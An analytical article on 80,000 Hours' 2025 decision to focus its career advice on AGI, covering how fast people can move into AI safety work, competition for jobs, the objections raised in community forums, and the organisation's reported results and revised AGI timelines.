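Matt Beard, an 80,000 Hours adviser who has spoken with hundreds of people hoping to work on AI risk, thinks efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can move into the field within three months. They start with a couple of dozen hours of reading and listening, until they can hold a half-hour conversation about the main problems and a few possible solutions. They then study job postings to see which skills employers want, and test their fit with projects that take a weekend or a few evenings.

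Beard tells people to apply early for fellowships and jobs. About a quarter of their applications might go to dream jobs, half to their main target and the rest to safer jobs that build skills. Meanwhile, they should meet people in the field, get regular feedback and publish their work so that employers can judge it.

The timetable is tight for anyone with a full-time job. The initial reading alone takes about seven weeks at the half hour a day that Beard suggests. Someone who needed the full 200 hours in Todd's range would have to spend 15 hours a week for the three months.

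Beard reports that almost everyone he advised who found work in AI safety had followed these steps. This evidence leaves out people who followed the steps and didn't find work. For example, 45 successes would mean a 90% success rate if 50 people had followed the steps, but only 5% if 900 had.

Other estimates are longer. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises allowing about a year for learning and job hunting, and making sure you can afford it. In its review of technical research, 80,000 Hours says people have sometimes moved into the field in less than a year, but these were "exceptionally talented people" from other quantitative fields. Beard himself says that people without much relevant experience may first need to spend a year in a job outside AI safety.

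Three months is more realistic for other kinds of work. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd said organisations were short of people for operations, communications and policy, and newcomers could get into such roles within a couple of months. He also recommended fellowships, which last from three months to two years. A fellowship may count as a successful move into the field, but the fellow still has to find a permanent job.

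### Competition for jobs

Todd acknowledged on the podcast that many of these jobs are "very competitive". According to *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, an account from before mid-2024, most tech companies working on AI safety probably received more than 100 applications per position. Even one of the five best candidates was more likely to be rejected than hired.

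An applicant with a 1% chance at each job has only an 18% chance of getting at least one offer from 20 applications, while an applicant with a 20% chance at each has an 89% chance from just ten. These figures are too optimistic because they assume that each result is independent, when the same weakness can lead to repeated rejections. Still, spending a few months becoming a stronger candidate may help much more than sending more applications.

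Employers seem to favour short programmes as preparation for AI safety work. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Todd and a colleague asked 38 leaders of organisations working on AGI how people could best prepare. The leaders most often named BlueDot's courses, followed by the Talos Fellowship, the MATS research programme and fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI, none of which is a degree. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Conor concluded that people don't need ten years' experience or a niche skill set to contribute, and noted that 80,000 Hours' job board listed over 300 AI safety roles. Neither the recommendations nor the number of vacancies shows how many people who complete these programmes get hired.

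People interested in technical work can check their readiness before committing to a degree. The current career review quotes Google DeepMind's safety team, which said it would probably interview an engineer who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would immediately interview anyone who could fix a very serious bug in a major machine learning library with a few weeks' work.

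### Which advice depends on the AGI date

Much of this is ordinary career advice that would still make sense if AGI were 40 years away. The table compares the two cases.

| Current advice | Likely advice if AGI were 40 years away |
|---|---|
| Apply for jobs before deciding on more training | The same |
| Choose a PhD for its fit, supervisor and topic | The same |
| Test your skills cheaply and publish your work | The same |
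| Keep early skill building to about one to three years | Train for longer if the gains are large |
| From about 30, mostly use the skills you have | Keep investing in new skills well into mid-career |
| Be wary of starting ten years of training | Judge it mainly on fit and eventual impact |

The date of AGI matters most for people who can choose between a good job now and long training that would improve their later work only moderately. It matters less for people who can't yet get a job in the field, because an earlier date makes a quick move more valuable but doesn't make it easier. Beard thinks people should take timelines more seriously when weighing specific options, but shouldn't let them rule out building skills over a longer period. He wrote that if AGI came tomorrow, he probably wouldn't be in a position to help directly.

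## The 2025 decision to focus the organisation on AGI

80,000 Hours ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem for nine years before it made AI its main focus. During that time it also advised people on global health, animal welfare, nuclear weapons and other problems. Its 2015 page *Our impact* lists successes such as helping to create a charity that studies how to end factory farming. The page also lists a man who gave up plans for a philosophy PhD to work in finance and donate half his income.

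### From building a community to working on AI

Todd explained his own choices in those years on the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026. In 2015 or 2016, 80,000 Hours put out what he called a "mini call to action", telling people it was a good time to work on AI. OpenAI had just started, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had recently come out and DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol.

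Todd didn't follow this advice himself. He thought he could do more by building effective altruism, which suited his skills and would bring in many other people. He was also very uncertain about AI, and a community of people who want to do good in general can switch causes once it becomes clearer which problem matters most.

That flexibility is less valuable if AGI is close, because the community has less time to find out which problem matters most and switch to it. Todd said the case for working directly on AI kept getting stronger as timelines shortened. He now almost wishes he had followed the original advice, because many of the people who did are in senior positions in nonprofits, safety teams and governments. He didn't say how many others followed it and didn't advance as far.

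### What changed in March 2025

80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. It gave three reasons. It thought AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought that people could still influence how AGI turned out, because laws and norms were not yet settled, and that it could help more people do so.

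One commenter on the forum version of the announcement objected to its use of a Metaculus forecast, because an AI could meet the forecast question's conditions without being able to replace most knowledge workers. Niel Bowerman, chief executive since January 2024, agreed that the question was a "mediocre proxy" and said he had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. Internally, 80,000 Hours mostly used Google DeepMind's definition, under which AGI performs as well as at least half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

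80,000 Hours set four goals for 2025: to understand the risks better, to explain why and how people can help, to connect them with jobs, and to work faster and automate more. The table shows what it planned for each programme.

| Programme | Before | Plan from March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Many cause areas | New articles only on topics that matter for AGI |
| Podcast | About 12 of 38 main episodes on AI in 2024 | About 80% on AI |
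| Job board | Staff looked for roles in several cause areas | Higher bar for other causes, and more automated selection |
| Advising | Priority for people interested in AI | Higher bar for people mainly interested in other problems |
| Headhunting | Focused on AI | No change |
| Video | New programme | Mainly AI |

Advising and headhunting changed little because they had already moved towards AI. Articles and the podcast changed much more, since work on other subjects there takes time away from AI. Staff would choose topics by how much the work helps AI go better, rather than how closely it relates to AI. Pandemic prevention still qualified because AI could make engineered pandemics more likely.

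80,000 Hours kept its old articles and recordings online and went ahead with publishing its general career guide as a book. It also said that some people who want to do as much good as possible should still work on other problems.

### Can people and organisations switch back?

In an April 2025 article for 80,000 Hours, *The case for prioritising AI risks*, Todd argued that people who switch to AI for five years have little to lose, because they can go back to their previous path if transformative AI doesn't arrive. He made exceptions for people who can't change careers now, who would be far better at something else or who doubt the arguments.

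People who switch may find it hard to return, and they also give up the good they would have done in their old jobs. Suppose someone does one unit of good a year and switches to AI for five years. If AGI doesn't arrive in that time, their AI work is worth nothing and they need another year to get back to where they were, so they lose six units. At a 40% chance of AGI within the five years, switching is worthwhile only if the AI work does at least 2.8 times as much good a year as the old job in the case where AGI arrives.

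If the person could return without losing any time, that threshold would fall only to 2.5. If they could never return, and lost another 20 years of useful work, it would rise to 8.5. Todd is therefore right that being able to go back matters, but a small delay makes little difference. The chance of AGI matters more. If it were 10%, someone who could return within a year would need AI work that did almost 12 times as much good. These thresholds overstate how much good most AI safety work would need to do, because that work would still be useful if AGI came a few years late.

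80,000 Hours could easily reverse parts of the decision. It could promote its old articles again within days, and its job board still lists roles in other fields. But articles on global health or nuclear weapons go out of date, and researchers hired for their knowledge of AI may not be able to update them well. People who see 80,000 Hours as an AI organisation may not look to it for other advice. Returning to other subjects would also matter less if other careers organisations were covering them by then.

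### Objections and replies

In the forum discussion of 80,000 Hours' announcement, a commenter asked whether the organisation would lose credibility for years if AI progress levelled off before transforming society. Arden Koehler, who runs the website, replied that its reputation might suffer. Koehler thought slow progress would probably be bad for the organisation's impact but good for the world, and would not regret having stated an uncertain view openly. Another commenter pointed out that 80,000 Hours would also gain credibility if it proved right. AI progress had not levelled off by late 2026, but 80,000 Hours had by then moved its estimate of AGI's arrival to a later date, so some risk to its reputation remains.

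A commenter who works on AI full-time raised an objection that applies even if AI progress continues. They argued that shorter timelines don't show that AGI is more dangerous, and that putting existential risk above all other causes seems to require longtermism, the view that improving the lives of future generations is among the most important things people can do. They thought an organisation that attracts people with a general interest in doing good should therefore support a range of causes. Koehler agreed that AI wasn't certain to be the most pressing problem, but thought its risks were high enough that putting them first didn't require extreme assumptions, though it might require some concern for future people.

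#### A separate organisation for AI

Several people wanted 80,000 Hours to remain a general careers service and start the AI work under a new name. One of them argued that newer groups couldn't quickly replace its 13 years of experience, its search rankings and the trust it had built. The same person added that if AGI was five years away, experts on nuclear war and pandemics needed to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecasts.

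Koehler said that staff were considering a second website, perhaps called "10,000 Hours", but that a new organisation would take too much time. Cody Fenwick, a colleague, said the main question was how to use their existing staff and website. Fenwick agreed that work on nuclear and biological risks remained important, and said the new strategy covered that work where it affected a world with advanced AI.

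Another commenter asked whether other organisations could more easily fill the gap in general careers advice or the one in AI careers advice. The answer depends partly on when AGI arrives. Probably Good already gave general careers advice and Animal Advocacy Careers covered animal welfare, but both were much smaller than 80,000 Hours. If AGI is likely within five years, nobody has time to build a new AI careers service with a comparable audience. If it is 20 years away, a separate organisation looks much more attractive.

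#### Fewer people entering through other causes

In the 2024 survey of the effective altruism community, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved. The co-founder of a French donation organisation said they found effective altruism through the site while looking for general careers advice, and would have skipped a site about AI. They later gave the largest share of their donations to AI. Narrowing the site to AI could therefore lose some people who would have ended up working on AI or funding it.

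A student organiser at the University of Chicago said their group would probably stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice. Another commenter thought the new openness was better than appearing neutral while having strong views about where the advice should lead.

Chana Messinger, the head of video, called the likely loss of newcomers "definitely a hit" but thought the change was worth it overall. Bowerman replied that the organisation's purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to get people into effective altruism for its own sake. Koehler hoped that a more urgent message would attract older people who hadn't responded to the previous one.

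The number of newcomers to effective altruism doesn't seem to have collapsed. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which works to expand the community, reported that it had far exceeded its growth targets a year into its new strategy. Its report covers CEA's own programmes, which might have grown even faster if 80,000 Hours had kept its broader focus.

#### Little consultation and no published test

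Some people objected to how 80,000 Hours had made the change, including a student who complained that it had not consulted the community or given public warning, which left other organisations no time to prepare. A commenter replied that notice would mainly have made the news less of a shock. But a few months' notice could also have helped smaller careers services hire staff and university groups revise their courses. Messinger said 80,000 Hours had been discussing the change for more than a year, so it probably had time to give some warning.

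Bowerman apologised for the hurt the announcement had caused and later published the plans for each programme, partly because people had asked for them.

Another commenter asked 80,000 Hours to commit publicly to returning to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated amount, or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours had promised to identify signs that the plan was going wrong, such as new information about the course of AI or about the organisation's own impact.

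80,000 Hours does not appear to have published a test for when it would reverse the decision. None appears among the posts it listed under its team's name up to November 2026. In *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours*, 80,000 Hours (2026) says that its strategy would change if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem, but gives no figures or deadlines. Staff may have an internal test, but outsiders can't check whether they are following it. AI progress by late 2026 gave no reason to reverse course on forecasts of AI capability, so publishing a test then would have had little downside for 80,000 Hours.

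### Results so far

The fullest account of results is *80,000 Hours review: 2023 to mid-2025*, which mostly covers the years before the decision. 80,000 Hours (2025) warned that the review is more positive than it would otherwise be, because staff kept it short and problems are harder to write about clearly.

Between 2022 and 2024, the organisation grew from about 24 full-time-equivalent staff to 37, and its costs rose from $6.7 million to $10.4 million. The time people spent with its content rose by 30%, more slowly than costs, so the cost per hour of engagement rose from about $15 to $18. This figure is only a rough guide to efficiency, because it includes the costs of advising and the job board but not the time people spent using them.

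80,000 Hours kept growing after the decision. Its *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 reports that it had reached 50 staff by early 2026. In May, Koehler advertised eight more positions and described staff capacity as one of the organisation's biggest bottlenecks.

The largest gain in audience came from video. The first long film on 80,000 Hours' new channel, about *AI 2027*, had 5.1 million views by the time of the review, and total engagement in 2025 was already more than double that of all of 2024. The new strategy doesn't account for all of this growth, because 80,000 Hours had decided to start a video programme in mid-2024. Website visits fell in 2025, which it attributed mainly to spending less on marketing. It had found in its own analysis that paid advertising was not attracting promising users as cheaply as it wanted.

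#### Counting career changes

An audience matters to 80,000 Hours mainly if it leads people to better careers, which is much harder to measure than audience size. By April 2015 it had recorded 188 "significant plan changes", cases where people said 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career in a way they thought would do more good. More recent reports focus on people who found jobs or other opportunities through its services.

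By the time of the review, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through its job board in 2024 and 40 who had done so in 2025. A later survey of 91 organisations found about 181 more placements. These totals include fellowships, volunteer positions and scholarships as well as jobs. 80,000 Hours thinks the true number may be up to three times higher because many placements go unreported. But some of these people would have found the same role anyway, so the number who got a role because of the job board could be lower.

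People from the job board made up about 21% of the top candidates at the 45 organisations that gave usable answers. The board was also sending employers more weak candidates than in 2024.

The figures for headhunting are better evidence that 80,000 Hours made a difference. It identified 15 cases in 2025 in which an employer hired someone who hadn't been under consideration and hadn't applied another way. 80,000 Hours inferred that these roles would probably have stayed empty, but the employers might have hired someone else. Since 2023 it had learned of 24 placements influenced by its 491 searches, or about one for every 20 searches, although many were too recent to have led to a hire. *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*, from August 2026, says that about half the people eventually hired for roles 80,000 Hours had tried to fill had never been in its database.

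These counts don't show whether focusing on AGI did more good than the previous strategy would have. That would require a comparison of extra placements in AI with those lost in other fields, and 80,000 Hours has not published one. As of September 2026, the latest update listed in 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* covered the second half of 2025.

### What the later date shows

80,000 Hours kept the strategy when it replaced "AGI by 2030" with "within the next decade" in early 2026. In its May 2026 strategy, it wrote that AI able to do most economically valuable cognitive work would probably exist by 2040, and potentially much sooner. It explained in a note that it had chosen a conservative date to keep the page accurate for longer, so 2040 should not be read as its current forecast.

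The strategy therefore doesn't depend on AGI arriving by 2030. Only a few thousand people work on the risks, and governments are still deciding on the rules. These reasons for the strategy would apply equally well if AGI arrived in 2035. But the expected date must matter somewhat, because 80,000 Hours already considered AI the top problem in 2016 and still chose to cover many others.

The revision was only a mild test of the decision to focus on AGI, since it left AGI fairly likely within ten years. A median forecast of 2050, like the LEAP panel's, would test the decision more. With that much time, a community that can switch causes would regain much of the value Todd saw in it in 2016. 80,000 Hours hasn't said how far off AGI would have to seem before it broadened its work again, and it set itself a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course. Its decision to continue may therefore partly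 reflect reluctance to reverse a recent choice.

Some parts of the strategy depend more than others on AGI arriving soon. Explaining AI risks to a large audience would be useful even if AGI arrived in 2040. The case for headhunting depends more on an early arrival, because 80,000 Hours restarted it in 2023 partly to have an impact sooner. Doing little or no research on careers in other fields would be the hardest choice to defend if AGI were decades away.
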